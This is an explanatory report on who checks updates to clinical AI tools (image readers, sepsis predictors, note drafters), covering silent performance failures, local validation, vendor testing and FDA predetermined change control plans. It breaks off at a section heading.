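# Who should check updates to clinical AI, and whether automatic alerts are enough

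## What a clinical AI update is and who is involved

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learnt patterns from past medical data and applies them to the care of current patients. Hospitals use it to read scans, estimate which patients are likely to get worse, and write up consultations. Like other software, it changes after a hospital buys it. The vendor, the company that makes the tool, corrects faults, adds functions and retrains the model on new data. An update is any deliberate change to the tool, its settings or its underlying model.

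A tool's results can also change when nobody has updated it. A hospital may replace a scanner or reconfigure its record system, which changes the data the tool receives. This is an upstream change. The mix of patients may also shift over the years and change the tool's accuracy, which engineers call drift.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a system in which regulators judge a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same in use. This system was not developed for AI devices, which everyone involved expects to change.

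### Three common kinds of tool

Image-reading tools mark suspected findings on scans and X-rays, such as a brain bleed or a collapsed lung. Many also move those cases up the list of images waiting for a radiologist, the doctor who interprets them.

A risk-prediction tool calculates a score from data in a patient's electronic health record, such as test results, pulse, age and medicines. The score might estimate the chance that a patient on a ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool recalculates the score as new data arrive and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

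A note-drafting tool records the conversation between clinician and patient and uses generative AI, which produces new text, to write a draft note. The clinician then corrects and signs the note. Mistakes in a draft are harder to count than wrong marks on a scan, because one sentence can be invented while the rest are accurate.

Note drafting, the newest of these uses, is already the most common in US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, with 73% using it to draft notes, 70% to predict risks for inpatients and 55% to help read images. These figures count a hospital trying a tool in one clinic the same as a hospital using it on every ward. Still, hospitals that used any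 AI reported an average of about nine of the sixteen uses on the questionnaire, each of which can change.

British figures cover radiology only. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to pick out features on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The college is the specialty's professional body, and its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* had a 100% completion rate.

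The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026, about 76% of them in radiology. The FDA granted 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. A new version of a device gets its own entry if it goes through its own submission, and when Alshahrani merged the versions, about 1,195 devices remained. One company, Aidoc, had 35 entries for six product names. The list is therefore partly a record of updates, but only of those that went back to the FDA.

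The official count also seems to omit note drafters, the kind of clinical AI that most American hospitals use. Note drafters use generative AI, and the Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it.

### How a new version reaches the hospital

The most visible way to deliver an update is local installation. The vendor sends the new version, and the hospital's IT staff choose when to install it on the hospital's own servers. They can try it on a spare machine first and keep the old version in case they need it back.

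Some vendors instead push the update. The software still runs inside the hospital, but the vendor replaces the old version over a remote connection, perhaps overnight. The hospital may get a notice listing the changes. Whether it can delay or refuse them depends on the contract and on how the vendor built the product.

Other tools run on a remote server owned by the vendor or a cloud company. The hospital sends a scan or a recording and receives a result. When the vendor changes the model on that server, nothing changes on the hospital's computers that IT staff could notice. A note-drafting tool may also depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company often runs and changes on its own schedule.

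AI can also come built into a machine. Alshahrani classed about a quarter of the FDA's entries as imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and computed tomography (CT) scanners, in which the AI typically cleans up the image or helps to position the patient. An engineer who loads new software while servicing such a scanner updates its AI. The new software is also an upstream change for any separate tool that reads the scanner's images, and that tool's vendor may never hear of it.

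Tracking versions is therefore a separate task. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). The inventory must give the current version and the year it went into clinical use. The year alone is imprecise for a tool that changes several times a year.

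### Who is involved

The vendor designs the tool, tests each version and decides when to release it. It can compare results from many hospitals, which no single customer can do. A platform supplier often connects the vendor and the hospital. Its system runs tools from several vendors and delivers their results to the clinician's screen. The platform may also hold the usage logs and performance dashboards, so the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to settle which supplier does what. If a tool is built on a foundation model, the company behind that model is also involved, and the hospital may have no contract with it.

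The regulator decides whether a vendor may sell a product as a medical device and what evidence the vendor must supply. In the US, the regulator is the FDA, which can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. In the UK, it is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

Within the hospital, IT staff manage servers, connections and access. If anyone there knows that a version has changed, IT staff usually know first. Medical physicists look after the performance and safety of imaging and radiotherapy equipment, and know when a scanner's settings have changed. In the English health service, a clinical safety officer is a clinician trained in risk management who oversees the record of what could go wrong with a health IT system and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The clinicians who use the results are radiologists, ward doctors, nurses,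 and the radiographers who take the images.

These roles overlap. Among US hospitals that use AI, 51% reported in the survey that they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial products, for instance by rewriting the instructions that guide a language model. A hospital that rewrites those instructions has made an update and takes on the vendor's role for that change, even if it lacks a test team like the vendor's.

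### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the software meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what users and patients need in its intended use. An update can pass one check and fail the other.

An update to a clinical AI tool can meet its specification and still leave a department worse off. For example, the specification for a new version of a tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might require a result within one minute and a mark on at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. The new version passes the vendor's test, and an emergency department uses it to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first. Many of the department's patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest, because doctors have found and treated the problem. The old version tended to miss those images,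 but the new one correctly marks them and moves them to the top of the list, so a patient with a small, untreated collapse waits behind them.

A vendor can verify a new version in its own offices, but validation is harder to do from a distance because it depends on the patients, the equipment and how staff use the result. Mahadevaiah, RV and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, make a similar distinction for hospitals adopting a new tool. First, the tool is tested against its specifications and safety requirements. The vendor usually writes these tests, and local representatives attend them. A later stage, commissioning, adapts the tool to the site and tests its safety and performance there. These stages only loosely match verification and validation, because the first set of tests also includes trials by clinical users.

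### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

"At least 90% of the collapsed lungs" is a statement about sensitivity, one of three measures that come up whenever someone checks a tool of this kind. All three start from a count of cases. A true positive is a patient who has the condition and whom the tool marks; a false negative has it and goes unmarked. A false positive is a marked patient without the condition, and a true negative is an unmarked patient without it. Then:

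- sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)
- positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Suppose 1,000 patients have chest X-rays and 50 of them have a collapsed lung. The tool marks 45 of those 50 and 38 of the 950 without a collapsed lung. Its sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Its specificity is 912 out of 950, or 96%. Its positive predictive value, the share of its marks that are right, is 45 out of 83, or 54%.

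Suppose the same tool is used in a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have a collapsed lung. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it marks 9 of them correctly and about 40 healthy patients wrongly, so the positive predictive value drops to 18%. Staff there would reasonably feel that the tool had got worse, even though it hasn't changed.

The measures also differ in how much work they take. Calculating the positive predictive value means checking the 83 marked X-rays, while calculating sensitivity means finding the 5 missed cases among the 917 images that the tool left unmarked. An example audit from the Royal College of Radiologists has a simple form that reviews only the X-rays that the tool marked. Its fuller form compares the tool's results with the radiologists' written reports, using software to search the text, and has people, ideally expert radiologists, examine the disagreements.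 Even the fuller form counts a collapsed lung as a true negative if both the tool and the radiologist missed it.

### Flags, alerts and human review

A flag is the tool's output about a patient, such as the mark on one patient's X-ray. An alert is an automatic message about the tool itself, sent when a measure of its behaviour crosses a set limit. Hospital staff often use "alert" for both, and "alert fatigue", the habit of ignoring warnings that come too often, normally refers to warnings about patients. The two need separate names because a failing tool can produce flags all day without triggering an alert.

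In the X-ray example, the tool flags 83 images in every 1,000, and the hospital has set an alert to go off if that number rises above 120 or falls below 50. After an update, the tool flags 30 of the 50 collapsed lungs and 53 healthy patients. Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the total is still 83, so the alert does not go off. A fall in performance that triggers no alert is a silent failure. Monitors may track more than one number in practice, but the risk is real, since updates to imaging software have already changed results enough to affect patients' follow-up.

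A clinician who reads one result is poorly placed to notice such a fall. A radiologist who disagrees with a flag corrects the error for that patient, but cannot tell from one case whether it is one of the expected false flags or a sign that the tool has worsened. Finding out takes human review, which here means a scheduled examination, by people, of how the tool performs over many cases. The Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes three activities: evaluation, before or at deployment; periodic audits against a reference standard; and monitoring, the continuous or routine watching of performance and safety indicators. Human review is closest to the audit, and alerts come from automated monitoring.

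When an AI tool gives no warning, it is easy to assume that nothing is wrong. In an illustrative case from the same guidance, a radiographer sees an abnormality on a child's brain scan but does not raise it, assuming that the AI will move an urgent scan up the list. The tool is not designed to assess children, and the report comes several hours late. The missing flag in that case concerned one child, but a missing alert can lead staff to make the same assumption about every patient whose images or records pass through the tool.

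An update to clinical AI therefore raises two questions. The first is whether people must review the tool when its automatic monitoring has raised no alert. The second is who is responsible if a patient is harmed during that time: the vendor that changed the tool, the hospital that kept using it, the clinician who accepted its result, or the regulator that allowed it onto the market.

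## Which changes can alter what the tool reports

How much checking a change needs depends mostly on which step it affects between collecting the patient's data and showing the clinician a result. The tool takes in an image, a record or a recording, a model turns it into a score or a text, and a threshold or another setting determines what the clinician sees. A change to any of these steps can give the same patient a different result, while a change that affects none of them, such as a redesigned menu, normally cannot.

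Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis by Li and colleagues in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had gone through software-version updates. The figure doesn't show how many of those updates changed any results. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want "material" changes to the model, the data or the software version to trigger new validation in proportion to the change, but someone has to decide which changes are material before anyone has tested them.

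### New model weights

When a vendor retrains a model on more cases or rebuilds it, the new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can change every patient's score. The vendor knows first, and the hospital may learn only that a new version exists.

Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, measured how updating the software can change its results. The tool scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and people who score above a threshold go on to a laboratory test. The team used X-rays from 2,708 people in a screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive. The vendor, Lunit, ran versions 3.1 and 3.9 on the images without seeing the test results.

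The newer version was slightly better at telling the two groups apart, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.78 against 0.76 for the older one. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It does not depend on any threshold. But the newer version gave higher scores in general, with the median rising from 0.35 to 0.61. At the threshold that suited the old version, sensitivity rose from 90% to 96% and specificity fell from 46% to 23%. The programme would have sent 570 more people for testing, a rise of 36%, and found 17 more cases.

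A programme with a well-staffed laboratory might accept that trade-off, but keeping the old threshold would impose it without anyone having chosen it. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give little guidance on what changes between versions, and that users have had to discover changes for themselves. The shift between versions is a firmer finding than the specificity figures, which would differ in ordinary screening because most people in the sample had X-rays that a radiologist already thought abnormal.

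The Royal College of Radiologists describes a similar unexpected change in a tool that measures lung nodules, small spots on a chest CT scan that are occasionally early cancers. Shortly after an update, the tool began reporting different numbers and sizes of nodules from the previous version. An internal audit compared scans that both versions had analysed and found that they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. Even where they found the same nodules, the measured sizes differed significantly, and in about 20% of patients the difference was large enough to alter decisions about follow-up.

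The college names neither the product nor a source for this case. It also doesn't say how many scans the audit covered or which version was more accurate, so the case doesn't show that the update made the tool worse. The 20% figure is still worrying, because doctors judge a nodule partly by whether it grows. If one version measures the first scan and another measures the second, the software change can look like growth or hide it.

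*Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis*, a 2023 systematic review, notes that measured volumes can differ even between versions of the same software. It adds that several international societies firmly recommend using the same package and version throughout a patient's follow-up. Even an update that makes the tool more accurate can therefore disrupt care for patients already measured with the old version, and the hospital would need to run their earlier scans through the new one as well.

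Other comparisons are more favorable to updates. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, published in January 2026, compared two versions of a commercial mammography tool on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, the two versions performed nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

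An update can also improve a tool's average performance without benefiting some groups of patients. *Evaluating the Impact of Sex-Specific Artificial Intelligence on Bone Metastasis Detection* (Toilybayeva, Ideguchi and Kudo, 2026) compared two versions of VSBONE, a Japanese tool for detecting the spread of cancer on bone scans, using 1,421 scans from one hospital. The vendor had trained the older version only on men with prostate cancer and the newer one also on women with breast cancer. In women, specificity rose from 74% to 87% and sensitivity from 77% to 79%. In men, specificity rose from 84% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 82.0% to 79.7%.

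That loss amounts to about seven of the 306 men's scans that showed metastases, and may be due to chance. Still, a clinic that mostly scans men with prostate cancer would gain much less than the overall results suggest. Toilybayeva and colleagues also calculated the best threshold separately for each version. A hospital that installs the update without doing this may get worse results than they did.

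A new version can improve on some measures and get worse on others. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) tested five successive versions of Celsus, a Russian tool, on a set of 100 mammograms. The AUC rose from 0.73 in the first version to 0.91 in the fifth. But between the fourth version and the fifth, sensitivity fell from 92% to 85% while specificity rose from 78% to 93%. A department that made that update would have had fewer false flags but more missed abnormalities. Only half of the mammograms showed an abnormality, so each additional miss lowers sensitivity by two percentage points. Two of the authors work for the developer.

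An update can even change what the tool tries to predict. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in April 2026, reports that the first version used fixed coefficients, while the second is trained on local data and uses the current international consensus definition of sepsis. Two hospitals that both run "version 2" are therefore running different models, so a test at one cannot establish how well the tool works at the other.

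*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also from 2026, supports this. Across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, the model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, its positive predictive value was low, and staff received a large number of flags. The study recommends that each institution validate the model locally.

### A new threshold

A new threshold changes who gets flagged without changing the scores. If the tool stores its scores, the effect is easier to predict than that of new weights, because staff can apply the new threshold to last month's scores and count the flags.

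In the tuberculosis data, Codlin and colleagues raised the newer version's threshold from 0.217 to 0.480, which sent 505 fewer people for testing but missed 17 more cases. Sensitivity returned to 90% and specificity to 43%, neither significantly different from the old version's. At the threshold the programme would use, the update therefore made little practical difference.

Counting flags is quick, but choosing the right threshold requires known outcomes. A research programme based at the World Health Organization advises tuberculosis programmes to screen without the software at first, to collect enough local results to set a threshold. Programmes can also adjust the threshold step by step during use. Codlin and colleagues point out that either method is a burden and programmes may now have to repeat the work for each new version of the software.

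Whoever sets the threshold knows about the change first. That may be the vendor, which ships a default, or a hospital committee that wants fewer false flags. Clinicians will notice if flags suddenly double. They are much less likely to notice that a higher threshold has removed some correct flags, because those patients now look the same in the tool as patients who never needed one.

### A changed prompt or setting

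A prompt is the written instruction that steers a language model. In a note-drafting tool, it might specify the note's headings, its length and what to leave out. If a hospital adds an instruction to keep notes under 200 words, the model may drop the dose of a medicine or the fact that the patient has no chest pain. The model's weights stay the same, and the version number may too.

The person who edits the prompt, who may work for the hospital or the vendor, is the first to know it has changed. A change to the underlying foundation model can have similar effects on what the tool reports, even when nobody has edited the prompt.

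Changes to a prompt are hard to check because a language model can word the same note differently each time, so a word-for-word comparison of old and new drafts will show many differences, most of them trivial. Clinicians have to read pairs of drafts from the same consultations and look for facts the model has omitted or invented. Published before-and-after comparisons seem to be much scarcer for prompts than for image readers, so the case for checking prompts rests more on how the tools work than on measured harm.

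Other settings control which cases reach the tool and which results reach the staff. A routing rule might send the tool only scans of adults, and another setting might suppress repeat flags for the same patient. The 2026 sepsis study recommends this kind of silencing to reduce the burden on staff, and it may well be sensible. But a long silent period could hide the flag that marks a real deterioration, without changing the underlying score or its AUC. A test of the model alone would miss this, so someone has to follow a few cases all the way to the clinician's screen.

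### A security patch

A security patch closes a weakness that an attacker could use. It may apply to the AI tool, the operating system it runs on or a shared software component. Hospital IT staff often know about a patch first, and if they patch the operating system on their own servers, the AI vendor may not know.

Such a patch usually leaves the model unchanged, but it can still alter results if it replaces the component that decodes images or breaks a connection so that only part of an examination arrives. Incomplete transfers of this kind are well documented, though not as a result of patches. Vasilev and colleagues tracked Celsus across 112 medical facilities in Moscow and counted the examinations for which it gave no output or analysed only some of the four standard images. In several months the rate exceeded their 10% limit. The causes included misconfigured mammography machines, wrong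 settings by technicians, faults in the image archive and developer errors.

*A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety*, from September 2026, treats newly discovered vulnerabilities, and changes to a device or its surroundings, as reasons to reopen the device's risk assessment. The assessment therefore has to cover the risk of delaying an update as well as the risk of installing it, because delay can leave a known weakness open. A hospital cannot reasonably delay an urgent patch for weeks while radiologists re-read images.

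A reference set, a fixed collection of local cases with known answers, provides a quick way to check whether a patch has changed the model. If it hasn't, the tool should give those cases the same scores before and after the patch, apart from tiny rounding differences. A computer can compare the scores without a clinician.

### An upstream change

Who first learns of an upstream change depends on its source. A medical physicist or service engineer usually hears first about new scanner software, and the record-system team about a renamed laboratory test. They may not think of the AI tool. If a sepsis model still looks for a blood result under its old name, it may treat the result as missing for every patient. In pathology, the way tissue is prepared, stained and scanned affects the image. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that variation in these steps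 can make a tool less reliable when it moves between sites.

The second case from the Royal College of Radiologists concerns a breast screening site that had implemented a commercial AI tool and then installed a routine software upgrade on its mammography system. The college reports that the tool's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests, tripled to nearly 50%, although the AI itself had not changed. A new threshold for the upgraded software brought the rate back into line with clinical expectations.

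The 2023 research behind this account differs from it in some important ways. It was retrospective, so the tool read 55,916 stored screening examinations from one Scottish region, taken between April 2016 and March 2019, and its results did not affect anyone's care. An earlier consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists did describe the evaluation as retrospective.

The figure of nearly 50% also had another cause. With the threshold that the vendor had set in advance, the tool recalled 48% of women over the whole period, before and after the upgrade. Nobody had previously evaluated it on this model of mammography machine. The effect of the upgrade stood out only after the vendor used local data to set a higher threshold for the site. At that threshold, the monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% with the old machine software and between 24% and 39% with the new.

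The image change roughly tripled the number of women the tool would have called back. Coincidence is unlikely, since four machines received the upgrade on different dates and each showed a jump at its own date. The researchers traced the cause through the technical information stored with each image. The radiologists' own results would not have revealed the problem, because the change made no apparent difference to their reading. The first reader's monthly recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8% throughout, and accuracy did not suffer.

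The vendor then set separate thresholds for the old machine software (0.27) and the new (0.43). On the test data, the recall rate fell to 13%, and the tool still marked 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, compared with 261 for the first reader. The college's phrase about clinical expectations is generous, because 13% is well above both the first reader's recall rate of 5.4% and the UK standard of less than 9%. The college also credits the tool with high sensitivity for interval cancers. The tool would have recalled 47 of the 138, about a third, though screening had missed all of them.

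These machines and this version of the tool are now out of date, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products, but AI tools can still be sensitive to equipment. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from three devices in a Swiss screening programme and stated their main result in the title, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (March 2026) reported that when researchers tried Google's mammography tool on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

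The quick comparison on a reference set that suits a security patch won't show the effect of a scanner software update. The set's images were made with the old software, so the tool will score them exactly as before. The hospital needs new images from the updated scanner. It can compare the rate of flags before and after the update, and have people check enough of the new cases to see whether accuracy has changed. Drift raises a similar problem but has no installation date to separate before from after.

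### Whether most patches are harmless

A hospital IT manager might object that most patches pose very little danger because they fix a crash, speed up a screen or close a security hole, and that testing them all would waste clinicians' time. Some people who have found real problems with updates support this view. Codlin and colleagues write that changes to speed or the user interface are unlikely to affect accuracy and that programmes could adopt them rapidly. Vasilev and colleagues ran a full accuracy test after changes to the model's architecture, but considered one redundant after code corrections that left the architecture and core functions unchanged, and relied on continued monitoring instead. Published cases probably also exaggerate the danger, since people tend to investigate an update when something odd has happened.

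The objection is probably right about most patches. But it helps a hospital only if the hospital can tell which patches those are, and hospitals generally have to rely on the vendor's description. The Scottish upgrade was a routine improvement to a mammography machine, and nothing marked it as a change to an AI tool. Like new scanner software, a correction to the code that prepares images can change what the model receives, even though a developer would honestly call it a bug fix.

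The objection is a good reason not to require full validation for every patch, but it doesn't rule out a simple test of the claim that nothing has changed. If the scores on the reference set match, IT staff can install the patch and confirm that complete examinations still arrive. If the scores differ, the patch needs the same checks as new weights, however the vendor describes it. If a vendor bundles a security fix with a retrained model, the whole release needs those checks, or the vendor should supply the fix separately.

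| Kind of change | Who usually knows first | Depth of check |
|---|---|---|
| Menu, layout or speed only | Vendor | Confirm that scores on the reference set match and that results display correctly |
| Security patch or code fix | Vendor or hospital IT staff | The same comparison, plus a check that complete examinations arrive; treat any mismatch as new weights |
| New threshold | Whoever sets it, vendor or hospital | Apply it to stored scores; count the added and lost flags; check known cases among them |
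| Routing or silencing setting | Whoever edits it | Follow test cases from the source system to the clinician's screen |
| Changed prompt | Whoever edits it | Clinicians compare old and new drafts of the same consultations for omissions and inventions |
| New model weights | Vendor | Measure accuracy on local cases, including important patient groups; reset the threshold; re-measure earlier scans if the tool tracks growth |
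| Upstream change | Medical physicist, service engineer or record-system team | Collect new cases from the changed source; compare flag rates before and after; check accuracy and reset the threshold if needed |

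## What the vendor tests and what regulators approve before release

By the time a hospital hears about a retrained model, the vendor has usually tested it and decided whether a regulator must review it before release.

### How a vendor tests a new version

Suppose the vendor of the tool that flags collapsed lungs retrains it on more chest X-rays. The vendor starts with a risk assessment, listing the ways the change could harm a patient and estimating how likely and how serious each one is. For example, the new model might miss small collapses that the old one found, or flag so many healthy patients that urgent cases wait longer. The vendor then needs a safeguard or a test for each serious risk.

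Vendors can base this process on existing standards. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points to two international ones, ISO 14971 for managing a device's risks and IEC 62304 for developing and maintaining its software. Since February 2026, US regulations have also incorporated ISO 13485, which covers a company's quality system, meaning the procedures and records it uses to control its work.

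Engineers then verify the new version against its specification. They might check that a result arrives within a minute, that the mark appears on the right patient's X-ray, and that functions nobody meant to change still work.

To measure accuracy, the vendor needs cases with known diagnoses, which it divides into three sets. It trains several models on the training data, uses the tuning data to choose between them, and uses the test data to measure how well the chosen one works. A model can partly memorise the cases it learnt from, so the vendor has to hold the test data back. The FDA's guidance on planned changes to AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), further recommends that test data generally come from several sites, different from those that supplied the training and tuning data.

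Even a separate test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a vendor tries ten retrained models on the same 300 cases and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is probably luck. The FDA therefore asks vendors who plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

The vendor should set its acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve, before it runs the test. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure makes the new version look best. A common criterion is non-inferiority, which means the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin.

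Say the margin is five percentage points of sensitivity. The new version scores one point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from four points lower to two points higher. It passes, because even the largest loss in the interval is within the margin. If a smaller test finds the same one-point loss, but with an interval from seven points lower to five points higher, the new version fails.

An update can pass overall but perform worse in one group of patients or on one type of scanner, so the vendor should also report results for these subgroups. These subgroups are often too small to give precise estimates. If the test set includes 20 children with a collapsed lung and the tool finds 18, its measured sensitivity in children is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

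Finally, the vendor writes release notes and labels the new version. Many US devices must carry a unique identifier, and each new version needs its own. The FDA also asks vendors how users will see the version number when they look at a result. A radiologist comparing two measurements of a lung nodule could then tell whether the same version made both.

### When a US vendor needs new authorisation

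Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the vendor shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A novel device of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

After a 510(k) clearance, the vendor must file a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change to the device's intended use. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval: with some exceptions, any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a further application.

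The vendor first decides whether a correction could have a significant effect. If it decides that the correction could not, it records the change in its own files and releases the new version. Vendors of devices with premarket approval must also mention such changes in periodic reports to the FDA. For other devices, the FDA may never review the decision unless it inspects the company or something goes wrong.

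Retraining is harder to classify. A vendor usually retrains a model to change its results, so the vendor will often need to make a new submission. But if every retraining required one, the vendor might leave an outdated model in use for longer.

### What a change control plan contains

A vendor can describe future changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it submits to the FDA when it first applies to sell the device or in a later submission. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the vendor can make those changes without applying again. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea to a 2019 FDA proposal, which Congress wrote into law in 2022.

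The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three-part structure of the December 2024 edition, which explains each part of a plan in detail. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the 2025 guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new submission.

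The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test. A vendor might plan to retrain the model on new data of the same kind, accept images from more makes of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients it previously had too little data on. The vendor must also state whether every hospital will get the same change, roughly how often updates will come, and whether a person or the software will carry them out.

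The last option would let a device keep learning during use. The FDA says it will consider such plans, but *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI after release, reports that vendors generally lock their models once a regulator authorises them.

The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the vendor will make and test each change. It covers four things:

- how the vendor will collect new data and keep the test cases separate
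- what will prompt retraining, and which parts of the model may change
- which measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria the new version must pass
- how the vendor will deliver the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards

If the new version fails a test and the vendor cannot resolve the failure, the vendor must record it and leave that change out. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, a commentary on the 2024 edition, notes that the FDA added the word "unresolvable" to the final text. The vendor may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of mislabelled images. Allowing this is reasonable, but it is the vendor who decides whether its explanation is good enough.

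The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the vendor will reduce the risks. It also covers the combined effects of the changes. For example, retraining a model to be more sensitive and adding a new type of scanner might each be safe alone but produce too many false flags together.

With a plan, the FDA approves the test in advance and doesn't see the result before release. The vendor produces the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own records. If the vendor later applies for another change, the FDA expects a summary of the changes already made under the plan but does not intend to review them again.

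The FDA recommends that the device's labelling, which includes its instructions, tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. These are recommendations, although the law allows the FDA to make labelling a condition of a particular plan. The FDA also asks whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update or decline the update, but it doesn't tell vendors to offer either option. A hospital may therefore have no right to refuse an update, even if the FDA has authorised the plan behind it.

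A plan cannot cover a new intended use, and the FDA expects most changes to a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for) to fall outside the plan too. The plan also doesn't cover a listed change if the vendor makes it without following the plan's protocol. In one of the FDA's examples, a vendor retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

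### The FDA's feeding-tube example

One of the guidance's invented examples resembles the collapsed-lung tool. The software checks hospital patients' chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. In its plan, the vendor proposes to retrain the model to raise sensitivity and to make the tool work with more X-ray machines.

The FDA uses letters in place of percentages, but a real plan would need figures, so suppose the plan is to raise sensitivity from 85% to 90%. The vendor collects new X-rays as the protocol prescribes, sets the test cases aside and retrains the model. Sensitivity on the test cases reaches 90%. The vendor also compares the tool's performance on the new machines with its performance on those it already supported, and finds the two statistically equivalent. It then updates the labelling, records the work and releases the new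 version without a submission to the FDA.

The vendor then uses the same collection of images to train the model to find collapsed lungs. The new function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the feeding-tube function, but it still needs a new submission because it isn't in the plan. The FDA has considered what happens when the tool misses a misplaced tube, but not when it misses a collapsed lung.

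The example sets no limit on false flags, which is a weakness if a vendor copies it too closely, because a vendor can raise sensitivity just by lowering the threshold. In the tuberculosis programme in Ho Chi Minh City, such a gain would have required hundreds of extra laboratory tests. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA asks how the vendor will make sure that a gain in sensitivity does not reduce specificity too much. The plan for a real device should set a numerical limit on that reduction.

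### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version uses only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If that information is missing, the software uses the first version instead. The vendor, IMVARIA, made this update under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device.

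*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The new version correctly identified three more patients with the disease and three more without it.

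The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so the new version passed easily, though the paper acknowledges that the improvement could be due to chance. The margin was generous enough that, with an interval of about that width, a version that found two or three fewer patients than the old one would probably have passed too.

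Margins like this become more worrying when updates are frequent. If each version can be three points worse than the one before, performance can fall nine points over three updates without any of them failing the test. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, which limits the total loss.

The subgroup results are more useful to a hospital than the overall pass. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8%, so the extra information did not help find early disease.

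Running both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, and the scans came from 23 scanner models. But the patients came from only two US centres, 86% were White, and the source collections ended in 2018. They were also the patients in the first version's main study, so the company already knew how that version had performed on them. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA.

### How many devices have plans

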